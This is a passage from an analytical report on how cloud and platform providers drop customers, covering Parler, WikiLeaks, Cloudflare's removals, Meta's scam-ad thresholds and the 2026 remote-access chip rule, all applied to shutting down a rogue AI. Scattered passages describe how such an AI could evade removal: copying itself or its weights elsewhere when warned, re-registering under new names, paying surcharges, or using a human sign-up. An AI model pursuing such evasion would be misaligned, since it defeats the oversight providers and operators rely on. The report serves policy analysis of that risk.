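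AWS gave up about $3.6 million a year by suspending Parler, or about 0.008% of the roughly $45 billion in sales Amazon reported for AWS in 2020. Losing that much would badly hurt a small host, but AWS could easily lose more if a few large customers or a group of skilled engineers left in protest.

### The clause that made it quick

Parler argued that its contract gave it 30 days to fix any breach. One clause did let either side terminate if the other left a material breach uncured for 30 days after notice. But the next clause let AWS terminate "immediately upon notice" whenever it had the right to suspend. AWS could suspend a customer for any breach of the agreement, so Parler would get the 30 days only if AWS chose to allow them.

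On 21 January 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington refused to make AWS restore Parler's service (*Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2021). Judge Barbara Rothstein noted that Parler hadn't denied being in breach of its contract, and she rejected the idea that the public interest favoured forcing AWS to host violent posts. Parler made no claim under the First Amendment, which protects speech from the government and doesn't bind private companies like AWS.

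The decision was preliminary, and the federal case ended before a full ruling. Parler dropped that suit on 2 March, according to Competition Policy International's *Parler Drops Antitrust Suit Against Amazon*, and sued again in a state court. Still, a provider with a contract like AWS's can expect to win the preliminary ruling, which decides whether the customer stays online. Parler was offline for the ten days between its complaint and the ruling.

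AWS seldom uses this power over content. Amazon Web Services' *Response to Congress Letter re Parler Suspension* (2021) reports that in 2020 the company acted against content or resources on about 75 accounts, out of millions of customers, not counting cases of spam, malware and phishing. AWS also said that it hadn't terminated any customer over content since 2017 and had only suspended the services that made Parler's site public. Parler replied in court that AWS had told it nothing could restore its service, which for a social network amounts to termination.

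### WikiLeaks and a senator's staff

AWS had removed a controversial customer much faster ten years earlier. In late 2010, WikiLeaks was releasing a collection of 250,000 classified American files. It turned to Amazon after hackers attacked its site, according to Kyiv Post's *Amazon blocks out WikiLeaks, but denies US pressure*. On 30 November, Senator Joe Lieberman's staff questioned Amazon about its relationship with WikiLeaks, and by the next day Amazon had stopped hosting the site.

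Amazon denied that a government inquiry had prompted its decision to drop WikiLeaks. In a statement printed in Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010), it said that it did not screen customers in advance but that WikiLeaks was breaking several of its terms, including those requiring that customers own or control the rights to their content and that the content not injure anyone. *WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying* (2010) reports WikiLeaks's reply on Twitter that this did "not accord with the facts on public record".

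WikiLeaks probably did breach Amazon's terms, since it plainly didn't own the files, but Amazon could have noticed that on the first day. CRN's *Amazon* reports that Senator Lieberman's office had asked Amazon to cut its ties with the site, and this very likely influenced the timing.

### Cloudflare's three reversals

Cloudflare sells websites protection against attacks that flood them with traffic. It doesn't usually host these sites, but a site that angers enough people may not stay online without such protection. Cloudflare has long argued that it should protect everyone, but it has made three well-known exceptions.

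The first was the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site that Cloudflare had protected for years, according to Gizmodo. In August 2017 the site published an article abusing Heather Heyer, a woman killed while protesting against a far-right rally in Charlottesville. Marzouk reports in *Cloudflare terminates service to Daily Stormer* that the domain company GoDaddy dropped the site after an outcry, and that Google and Zoho also turned against it. Cloudflare dropped it on 16 August, four days after Heyer's death.

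In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, gave a different tipping point: the people behind the site had claimed that Cloudflare secretly supported their ideology. In an email to staff quoted in New America's *Toeing the Line Between Censorship and Content Moderation* (2017), he called them "assholes" and said he'd "had enough". This was sufficient reason because the terms of service allowed Cloudflare to remove any user at its sole discretion.

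The second was 8chan, a barely moderated forum. In August 2019 a gunman killed 23 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, after apparently posting a manifesto there. Cloudflare announced the next day that it would cut 8chan off at midnight. In *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, Prince acknowledged that nearly the same thing had happened before the Christchurch mosque attack, more than four months earlier, and that the suspect in a California synagogue shooting had also posted on the forum. He also admitted that the removal "takes heat off of us" and would do little about the hatred.

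The last was Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users harassed people and published their personal details. BNN Bloomberg's *Cloudflare hints it won't cut ties to site linked to harassment* reports that the forum had recently driven a well-known transgender streamer into hiding. Cloudflare published a long defence of its neutrality on 31 August 2022, about ten days into a campaign against the site, and blocked Kiwi Farms three days later.

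Cloudflare denied in *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022) that it was blocking the forum directly because of the pressure campaign. It said that threats on the forum had escalated over the previous 48 hours into an immediate danger to life, and that the police were moving too slowly. In a message quoted in Initial Charge's *Cloudflare Blocks Kiwi Farms* (2022), the forum's operators complained that they got only a vague suspension notice, with no discussion beforehand.

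| Customer and provider | From first knowledge of the conduct to removal | From public outcry to removal |
|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, Amazon | Probably days | About a day after questions from Senate staff |
| Daily Stormer, Cloudflare | Years | Up to four days |
| 8chan, Cloudflare | More than four months after Christchurch | Under two days after the El Paso shooting |
| Parler, AWS | 54 days after AWS's first warning | Four days after the Capitol riot |
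| Kiwi Farms, Cloudflare | Probably years | About two weeks after the campaign began |

### Did attention cause the removals?

In its cases, Cloudflare tolerated a customer for a long time, then acted within days once public attention peaked. Parler fits this pattern less well because AWS had been sending warnings for weeks, and WikiLeaks was at Amazon too briefly to have been tolerated for long.

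The timing alone doesn't prove that the outcry caused the removals, because the danger often rose at the same moment. Parler had far more violent posts after the riot. The outcry and the danger are hard to separate at Kiwi Farms, since Cloudflare believed that the campaign had made the forum's users more aggressive. But Cloudflare had kept Kiwi Farms through years of harassment, and it had kept 8chan despite knowing about an earlier massacre.

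These are also the famous cases, and many others drew less attention. *Keeping the Lights On*, a May 2026 report by the ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, lists violent sites that still used Cloudflare. One of them, WatchPeopleDie, shows videos of real killings and had been a customer since April 2022. The ADL linked the site's users to six attacks that killed 12 people. One was a school shooting in Canada in February 2026, and Cloudflare was still serving the site three months later. Public anger may not get a site dropped if few people know which company keeps it online.

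ADL also reported the sites through Cloudflare's ordinary complaints form. Cloudflare gave no substantive answer to three of the reports, and dropped one site but later took it back. The ordinary process thus achieved much less than a public campaign, although ADL is a critic of Cloudflare and filed only a handful of reports.

Revenue can't explain why Cloudflare waited so long. In their defence of the company, *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach* (31 August 2022), Prince and Starzak wrote that most of Cloudflare's customers pay nothing and that most complaints concern those free customers. Cloudflare didn't mention fees in any of its three announcements that it was removing a customer. It was slow to remove those customers mainly because it disliked making such decisions and feared having to make more. A provider might hesitate over a rogue AI for the same reasons, even if the AI's payments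 were insignificant to it.

Removal also didn't keep these customers offline. The Daily Stormer came back quickly through a competitor of Cloudflare. DDoS-Guard, a Russian company, took on Kiwi Farms but dropped it on 5 September, and the forum was stable again from October, according to *No Easy Way Out* (2023). Parler took about five weeks to return, after at least six large hosts reportedly refused it. Those hosts knew they were dealing with Parler, whereas a rogue AI could apply to each new host under a different name.

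### Neutrality, and whether it would protect a program

Prince and Starzak compared Cloudflare to a telephone company, which doesn't cut people off for saying racist things, and to a fire department, which doesn't ask whether the owner of a burning house is a good person. They regretted the first two removals. After each, they wrote, authoritarian governments made many more demands that Cloudflare stop protecting human rights organisations, often quoting Cloudflare's own justification. Morris (2017) reports in *Daily Stormer Takedown Is 'Dangerous' for Free Speech, Says Electronic Frontier Foundation* that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, also called the Daily Stormer removals a dangerous precedent.

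Most of these arguments wouldn't help a runaway program. A provider would be removing it for acting outside anyone's control, not for its opinions, so the removal would set little precedent for silencing dissidents. The fire department comparison is also about protection from attack. Cloudflare feared that hackers would illegally attack a site once it stopped protecting it, and in 2017 some hackers had asked it to step aside. A company that evicts a program from its servers stops the program directly, so hackers would have nothing left to attack.

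Critics had already objected that Cloudflare applied its neutrality to more than speech. Spamhaus complained that sellers of bulletproof hosting used Cloudflare's services, and that for months every domain it had seen there from one registrar was associated with phishing. This is a closer precedent for a rogue AI than Parler is, because Spamhaus objected to what the customers did rather than what they said.

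Critics also say that providers profit from harm. Cloudflare says it applies the same rules to paying and free customers, and that it once donated all the fees from a site opposed to LGBTQ+ rights to a group that supported them. The donation removed the profit, but Cloudflare kept protecting the site. A provider that donated a rogue AI's payments in the same way would still be hosting the AI.

The arguments about fair procedure do apply to customers who use AI agents. Prince wrote in 2017 that due process mattered more than free speech here, because decisions shouldn't be arbitrary and customers should be able to know the rules. Tech Policy Press' *Is a Tech Company Ever Neutral* is critical of Cloudflare, but it also objects that infrastructure companies decide case by case, usually without citing clear, existing rules. A business whose AI agents do its bookkeeping has as much to lose from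 an arbitrary suspension as a newspaper does.

Mistakes are also more likely with agents than they were with Parler. Anyone could read Parler's posts, and Parler acknowledged that some broke the rules. A provider can't easily see whether an agent is acting for its operator, so it would learn a lot by asking the operator before cutting the agent off. But asking would warn a rogue AI, which might copy itself elsewhere before the operator replied.

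When AWS dropped Parler, it gave a day's notice, promised to preserve all of Parler's data, and offered to help move the data to other servers. Doing the same for a rogue AI would be dangerous, because the data could include the AI's own weights. A provider could instead stop the machines immediately, keep a sealed copy of everything on them, and then hear the customer's side. An innocent customer would lose some working time but none of its data.

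Someone would still have to judge the appeal. AWS told Congress that its own Trust & Safety team handles abuse reports and considers customers' replies, and it named no independent reviewer. Parler claimed that AWS had wanted to protect Twitter, a larger client. Judge Rothstein found only "faint and factually inaccurate speculation" to support this claim, but a cloud company that sells its own AI agents would face a similar suspicion if it shut down a competitor's agent.

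Cloudflare said in 2022 that infrastructure companies had no mechanism for working quickly with legal authorities when lives were at risk, and that it wanted one. Over the two weeks before it acted alone, it had reported threats posted on Kiwi Farms to police in several jurisdictions.

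## Scam advertisers at Meta

Cloudflare had little money at stake in the customers it dropped, but Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earned billions of dollars from scammers who bought advertisements. Meta sells its users' attention rather than computing, so it is only an analogy for a compute provider. But leaked documents provide a rare record of how its staff weighed the revenue from paying abusers against the cost of removing them.

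Reuters reported on the documents in a series of stories in November and December 2025, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Late in 2024, Meta projected that 10.1% of its revenue that year, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, including ads for illegal casinos and banned medical products. Another document put the revenue from "higher risk" scam ads, those with clear signs of fraud, at about $7 billion a year.

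Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, and said the documents gave a selective view of the company. According to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026), the Meta manager Rima Amin later told a London conference that "real scams" might have made up 3–4% of revenue in 2024. That would be $4.9 billion to $6.6 billion, close to the documents' $7 billion for higher-risk scam ads, so the dispute is mostly about which other ads should count toward the $16 billion.

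Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. The fall in reports is some evidence of progress, though users may also stop reporting scams if Meta doesn't act on their reports. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters who messaged users.

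### The 95% rule

Meta's automated systems estimate the probability that each advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if that probability was at least 95%.

If the estimates are accurate, 95 of every 100 advertisers with a score of 95% are scammers. Among advertisers just below a threshold *t*, *t* / (1 − *t*) scammers stay for each honest advertiser spared, which is 19 when the threshold is 95%. The ratio is lower at lower scores, so the table also gives the average for all advertisers between 50% and the threshold, assuming that their scores are evenly spread.

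| Threshold for a ban | Scammers who stay per honest advertiser spared, just below the threshold | Average between 50% and the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.3 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6 |
| 99% | 99 | 2.9 |

If 10,000 advertisers had fraud scores evenly spread between 50% and 95%, the 95% rule would allow all of them to keep advertising, including 7,250 scammers and 2,750 honest advertisers. Lowering the threshold to 90% would remove about 1,030 of the scammers and about 80 of the honest advertisers.

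A company that chooses a 95% threshold is acting as if wrongly banning an honest advertiser were 19 times as bad as leaving a scammer on the platform. That threshold is higher than the one implied by the English jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which is about 91%. Blackstone was writing about criminal punishment, which is much more serious than losing an advertising account, though losing an account could ruin a small shop that finds all its customers on Instagram.

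The ratio would be lower if Meta's systems were overconfident. If only 80% of the advertisers with a score of 95% were really scammers, four scammers would stay for each honest advertiser spared.

Large advertisers got even more leeway. According to one document, Meta would block a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for promoting financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay active. Some difference is reasonable, because an advertiser that runs 60 times as many ads will draw more false alarms, but its honest ads don't reduce its victims' losses.

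### Charging suspects more

Advertisers on Meta bid for ad space in an auction. In 2024, Meta began charging suspected scammers below the 95% line more to win, a practice the documents call "penalty bids". Meta did this to make scams less profitable and show them to fewer people.

If a suspected scam advertiser spends $100,000 a month and Meta starts charging it 25% more per ad, the effect on Meta's revenue depends on how far the advertiser cuts back. Meta's monthly revenue from the advertiser rises to $112,500 if it buys 10% fewer ads, stays the same if it buys 20% fewer, and falls to $87,500 if it buys 30% fewer. Stone said that tests in the months after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower total ad revenue. The policy thus seems to have reduced scams and cost Meta some revenue, with the higher prices recovering part of the loss.

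Penalty bids also give Meta a reason to keep suspected scammers as customers. In the first section's terms, they increase *R*, the customer's bill, so an ordinary advertiser taking the customer's place no longer makes up for the lost revenue. The extra money goes to Meta rather than to the victims, and honest advertisers who are wrongly suspected pay it too.

Meta found that more than half of the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules against deceptive practices. It responded by charging the company more. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with Beijing Tengze, but gave no date. A reporter who visited the mountain town where the company listed its address, nearly two hours from Beijing, found that the address did not exist.

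### A ceiling on lost revenue

In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, according to a document. That limit was about $135 million out of $90 billion, and revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest ads counted toward it. Over six months, Meta earned $3.5 billion from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk. Even if the team made no mistakes, it could therefore have removed only about 4% of that revenue before reaching the limit.

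Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's other targets partly support this. The company planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025. At 2024 revenue, that is a cut of $4.6 billion a year. It would be hard to achieve under a strict ceiling of $135 million per half-year unless other advertisers replaced most of the money. But the manager in charge treated the figure as a constraint, telling staff to be cautious because "we have specific revenue guardrails".

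Meta's experience in China suggests that the revenue at stake limited enforcement, as well as the difficulty of catching scammers. Chinese companies bought $18.4 billion of ads in 2024 to reach people abroad, and Meta calculated that about 19% of this came from scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. On the full year's sales, that reduction would be worth about $1.8 billion. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%.

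One document links the end of the team's work to a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck", meaning chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. Stone replied that the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure and had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

Most of the Chinese ads came through 11 large agencies, which let smaller agencies use their accounts. As with MaxiDed's resold servers, the company providing the service often didn't know who the final customer was. When Meta's systems flagged an ad from a large agency, the ad stayed up until a person had reviewed it, which could take days. In May 2025, staff found that 800 accounts had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month, mostly under this protection. An employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, and a colleague answered that "the revenue impact is too high".

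Staff proposed closing only the worst accounts, which brought in $2.8 million a month from such ads. They first wanted to check that colleagues responsible for growth didn't object. Stone said the figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

### Fines compared with revenue

Meta expected regulators to fine it over scam ads, and one document put the likely penalties at up to $1 billion. Another, from November 2024, said Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the legally riskiest scam ads, which almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. The same document said Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation, rather than voluntarily do more to vet advertisers. Stone denied that this was company policy.

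The $3.5 billion overstates what Meta would lose by removing these ads, because the next-highest bidder in the auction would take the space. Suppose Meta could avoid $1 billion a year in fines by giving up the $7 billion a year it earns from the riskiest ads. Removing them would save Meta money if other advertisers replaced more than about 86% of the lost revenue. Meta's staff apparently expected a smaller share to be replaced under a related measure, checking the identity of every advertiser. They estimated that these checks would cost about $2 billion to set up and could reduce total revenue by up to 4.8%, or $7.9 billion a year.

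Taiwan's regulators changed this calculation by telling Meta it would owe $180,000 for every scam ad it ran from an unverified advertiser. Meta had been earning about $342 million a year in Taiwan from ads that broke its rules, so about 1,900 fines would have equalled a year of that revenue. Staff calculated that the fines for disobeying would exceed Meta's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to verify advertisers before the deadlines.

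A fine for each scam ad works better than a single large settlement because the total penalty rises with every additional ad. Taiwan also needed few such fines. In 2025, it fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations. Its digital ministry said that investment scam ads fell by 96%, although Taiwan had also introduced several other measures. In Meta's own tests, verifying advertisers immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it.

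Meta's systems showed many of the ads more often to people in countries without the rule. This recovered much of the lost revenue, and staff acknowledged that it also moved the harm to those countries.

### Meta in 2026

Meta has since extended its checks on advertisers. In March, Meta (2026) said it wanted verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. The share was 55% in 2024, so it was already rising when Reuters published the documents. Meta says the other 10% will come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. Even so, 10% of Meta's 2025 revenue is more than $20 billion.

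Users' lawsuits have so far posed little threat to Meta in American courts. In June, a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over investment scams on Facebook because federal securities law barred the claims, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reports that two similar cases, involving nearly $30 million in losses, failed for the same reason. In a case brought by the Consumer Federation of America, Meta has invoked Section 230, the American law that protects online services from liability for much of what their users post. The federation replied that the law does not grant "sweeping immunity", according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026).

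Governments could cost Meta more. On 22 October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state objects to Meta charging suspected fraudsters higher prices and wants the company to hand over its profits from the ads. Meta calls the suit unfounded.

On 3 December, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) puts Meta's 2025 revenue at more than $200 billion, so the maximum fine based on that year would be over $12 billion. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and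 said it had removed 159 million scam ads in the past year.

A $12 billion penalty would exceed a year's revenue from the higher-risk scam ads, but that is the legal maximum, and Meta may pay nothing. *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that a New Mexico judge recently ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a privacy case. Meta's old estimate of $1 billion in penalties for scam ads therefore looks low.

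### How far the comparison with cloud providers goes

A compute provider would find a 95% certainty threshold even harder to meet than Meta does. Meta can examine an ad and the website it leads to, whereas AWS says it doesn't inspect the contents of customers' machines. If AWS waited until it was 95% sure that an agent was rogue, it would rarely act before someone complained.

The right threshold also depends on how much each kind of mistake would cost. If suspending an honest customer costs *A* and leaving a rogue agent online costs *B*, a provider should suspend once the probability that the agent is rogue exceeds *A* / (*A* + *B*). Suppose *A* is $50,000 and a rogue agent would do $10 million of damage to outsiders. Ignoring the rent, a provider that had to pay for all the damage should suspend at a probability of about 0.5%. If it expected to pay for 1% of the damage, it would wait until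 the probability reached 33%. A 95% threshold would suit a provider that expected to pay for less than 0.03% of the damage.

Meta also had far more revenue to lose than a cloud provider would with a single rogue AI. If AWS had limited lost revenue to 0.15% of its 2020 sales, the ceiling would have been about $68 million, enough to drop nearly 19 customers as large as Parler. The ceiling would matter if the provider's test for rogue agents also flagged many honest customers, because managers might then loosen the test to protect revenue, which would also help a rogue AI.

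In another respect, Meta had more reason to act than a cloud provider would, because the scam advertisers took money from Meta's own users, who could leave.

Charging suspects higher prices would work especially badly in cloud computing. A scammer who has to pay more buys fewer ads and reaches fewer people, but a rogue AI that can afford the surcharge keeps the whole server, and the provider earns more by letting it stay.

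## Chinese companies renting advanced chips

The Chinese companies that rented advanced AI chips in foreign data centres generally paid their bills and broke no law, whereas Meta's scam advertisers broke its rules and often the law. Many American politicians still saw the rentals as a threat to national security. One contract was worth $1.2 billion, so the case shows how compute providers treat very profitable customers whom a government distrusts but hasn't yet told them to refuse.

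### Why companies could rent what they couldn't buy

In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, partly because the chips can train AI for military use. Sellers need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS has normally presumed that it would refuse licences for the best chips. In January 2026 it relaxed this policy slightly, and it now considers some sales of less powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case (Federal Register, 2026).

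These rules applied to chips that crossed a border, but when an engineer in Shanghai logs in to a server in Malaysia, only data crosses. BIS advised in 2009 that supplying computing power over the internet fell outside its export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Tan writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Carnegie Endowment, May 2026) that Chinese companies could legally rent chips even in data centres inside the United States.

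BIS could have closed part of this gap without a new law by attaching conditions to its licences for chips going to foreign data centres, but Tan notes that it hadn't used this power. Lawyers would therefore usually have told a provider that it could rent to a Chinese company. BIS now takes a stricter view of some past arrangements, but another law firm's analysis, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), calls BIS's claims about the legal status of those arrangements contestable.

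### The tenants and their contracts

The rentals were public knowledge early on. In March 2023 the Financial Times reported that iFlytek, a Chinese voice-recognition company already on an American blacklist, was renting Nvidia's A100 chips. The Information later reported that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese companies Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Many smaller providers in the United States, Europe and Asia were willing to serve the same customers.

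In August 2024 Reuters reviewed Chinese public tenders and found at least 11 state-linked entities that had sought restricted American technology through cloud services. Four named AWS, which they reached through Chinese intermediaries. Some of the sums were small, such as the roughly $28,000 that Shenzhen University paid for an AWS account with access to Nvidia chips. AWS said it complied with all applicable American laws, which was probably true, but its statement didn't address whether it wanted such customers.

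Other Chinese customers were much larger. In *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a ChinaTalk discussion of American export controls, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis called ByteDance, which created TikTok, a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion, more than 300 times what Parler was paying AWS in a year, for access to 15,000 B200 chips.

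Chinese customers had also reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years. A provider that borrowed money to build for such a customer would have trouble dropping that customer halfway through the contract. Tan cites a forecast that the region's data-centre market will exceed $30 billion by 2030.

### Proposals to make clouds check identities

Know-your-customer rules require a company to verify who a customer is before serving them. Banks have been subject to such rules for decades, but American cloud providers have mostly decided for themselves how much to ask their customers.

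On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. He was worried about hackers who rented American servers to attack American targets and moved on before investigators could trace them. The order covered free trials as well as paid accounts.

The department published a detailed proposal three years later, in January 2024. The proposal would have required providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, verify the customer's identity, and keep the records for two years after the account closed. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with hacking, a duty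 that came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The department could have exempted providers that ran a good enough programme against abuse, which would have given them a reason to look for abusers themselves.

Industry groups objected to the cost, the risk to privacy, and the advantage that foreign competitors without such duties would gain. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them, so American customers would have faced extra questions too. Another objection was that serious criminals would use false identities.

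The fraud cases support that last objection. Ho Jun Jia allegedly opened his accounts with a Californian's stolen identity, so a provider that accepted it would have treated him as a domestic customer. Charles Parks lived in Nebraska, so the duty to verify foreign customers wouldn't have covered him. A rogue AI would also avoid the duty if it found an American willing to sign up for it.

The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule, and Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The proposal seems to have gone no further. In May 2026, Tan still described identity checks as something future controls on cloud access would have to require.

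Congress tried a different approach with the Remote Access Security Act, which would treat remote use of a controlled chip as an export. BIS could then require licences for rentals and penalise providers that didn't comply, including those with data centres in the United States. The House passed one version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House had passed a revised version by May 2026, when Tan reported that industry groups and foreign governments were resisting it.

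### The rule of November 2026

BIS used its existing powers to issue an interim rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, three years and eight months after the report about iFlytek. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip restrictions.

A scandal probably affected the timing. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, was suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after press reports about his relationship with Alice Huang of Megaspeed, though he soon returned. Johnson (2026) writes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Alice Huang reportedly helped broker $12 billion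 in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed.

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. But people had been expecting the measure for some time, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, which suggests that it could help the department answer its critics. The authorities had known about the conduct for years and acted when it became embarrassing, as Cloudflare did with the customers it dropped.

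Under the rule, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips abroad needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Computing power is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). Chinese companies include those whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The rule treats Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes in the same way.

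A chip's TPP is roughly how many trillion operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result. An H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The figures below are calculated from Nvidia's published speeds.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP per chip | Chips that reach the limit |
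|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300 | 54,000 to 60,000, depending on the server | 200 to 222 |

By this measure, Tencent's 15,000 B200s are about 45 times the limit, and INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips are about seven times the limit. A data centre can rent roughly 200 B300s to Chinese companies without needing a licence under this provision. Renting out that many would bring in about $1 million a month at the November 2026 index rate.

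Operators can't avoid the limit just by splitting a customer's work between buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit also applies to "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work as a single system. A data centre that bought chips for other customers and later switched them to Chinese customers could also need a licence.

Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". Ninety days is about 5% of a five-year contract, so this would be a sudden end for an owner with loans to repay. But it is much longer than the day's notice AWS gave Parler, and easily long enough for a customer to copy its data and finish a training run.

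The penalty of losing future supplies of American chips matters most to a data centre that wants to buy more. It would matter less to an operator content to run its existing machines until they wore out.

The rule also seems to leave one of Tan's two gaps open. It controls chip exports, which don't include sales between American companies inside the United States. A Chinese company that loses its servers in Malaysia might therefore still be able to rent some in Texas. Tan had warned in May that closing only the foreign route would encourage this, although Chinese companies probably prefer to keep their work away from American intelligence agencies.

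### Chip sellers went further than the law

Nvidia began pressuring its customers before the rule. By July 2026 it had cut its list of approved Asian buyers by more than half, according to *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026). On 3 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was telling data-centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*).

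Nvidia's sales staff and regional offices passed on the requirement orally, with nothing in writing, and it applied to customers everywhere, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026), a Russian summary of the same report. Foreign providers were unhappy. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the response "It will definitely hurt business."

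After the rule took effect, some sellers of Nvidia's chips went further and told neoclouds they wouldn't supply chips if any of the capacity would be rented to Chinese companies, according to a 26 November CNBC report cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and its report doesn't show how many sellers did this.

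The Information then reported that Nvidia wanted neoclouds to provide lists of their customers and the capacity each needed before it would allocate any chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarises that report and also cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply with the new rule. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to those four countries and Brazil, except for buyers headquartered in the United States.

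| Reported | Condition | Did the law require it at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Nvidia removes more than half of its approved Asian buyers | No, though knowingly supplying smugglers was already illegal |
| 3 November | Nvidia's partners must do at least 51% of their business with companies that aren't Chinese | No |
| 26 November | Some sellers refuse neoclouds that rent anything to Chinese companies | Only partly: the rule allows rentals below its limit |
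| Late November | Nvidia demands customer lists before allocating chips | Only partly: the rule requires checks on customers, but not necessarily these lists |

The sellers have reason to be strict because they risk penalties if they knowingly supply a data centre above the limit, while the neocloud collects the Chinese customer's rent. If a seller can find another buyer for the chips, a total ban costs it very little and saves it from counting anyone's TPP. Hetzner's ban on everything "even remotely related" to mining may have appealed to its staff for a similar reason.

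Nvidia's 51% requirement was much weaker, since it allowed a provider to do almost half its business with Chinese companies. Nvidia adopted it while the US government was already tightening its restrictions, and may have hoped that setting its own limit would prevent a stricter one.

### What the rule cost the industry

Thousands of B300s went up for sale after the rule took effect, many of them meant for data centres with Chinese tenants. B300 rents fell by about 7% in a month. Jefferies, an investment bank, estimated that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Faisal reports that shares in the neoclouds Nebius and CoreWeave fell by 26.7% and 19.9% from 13 November to the end of the month.

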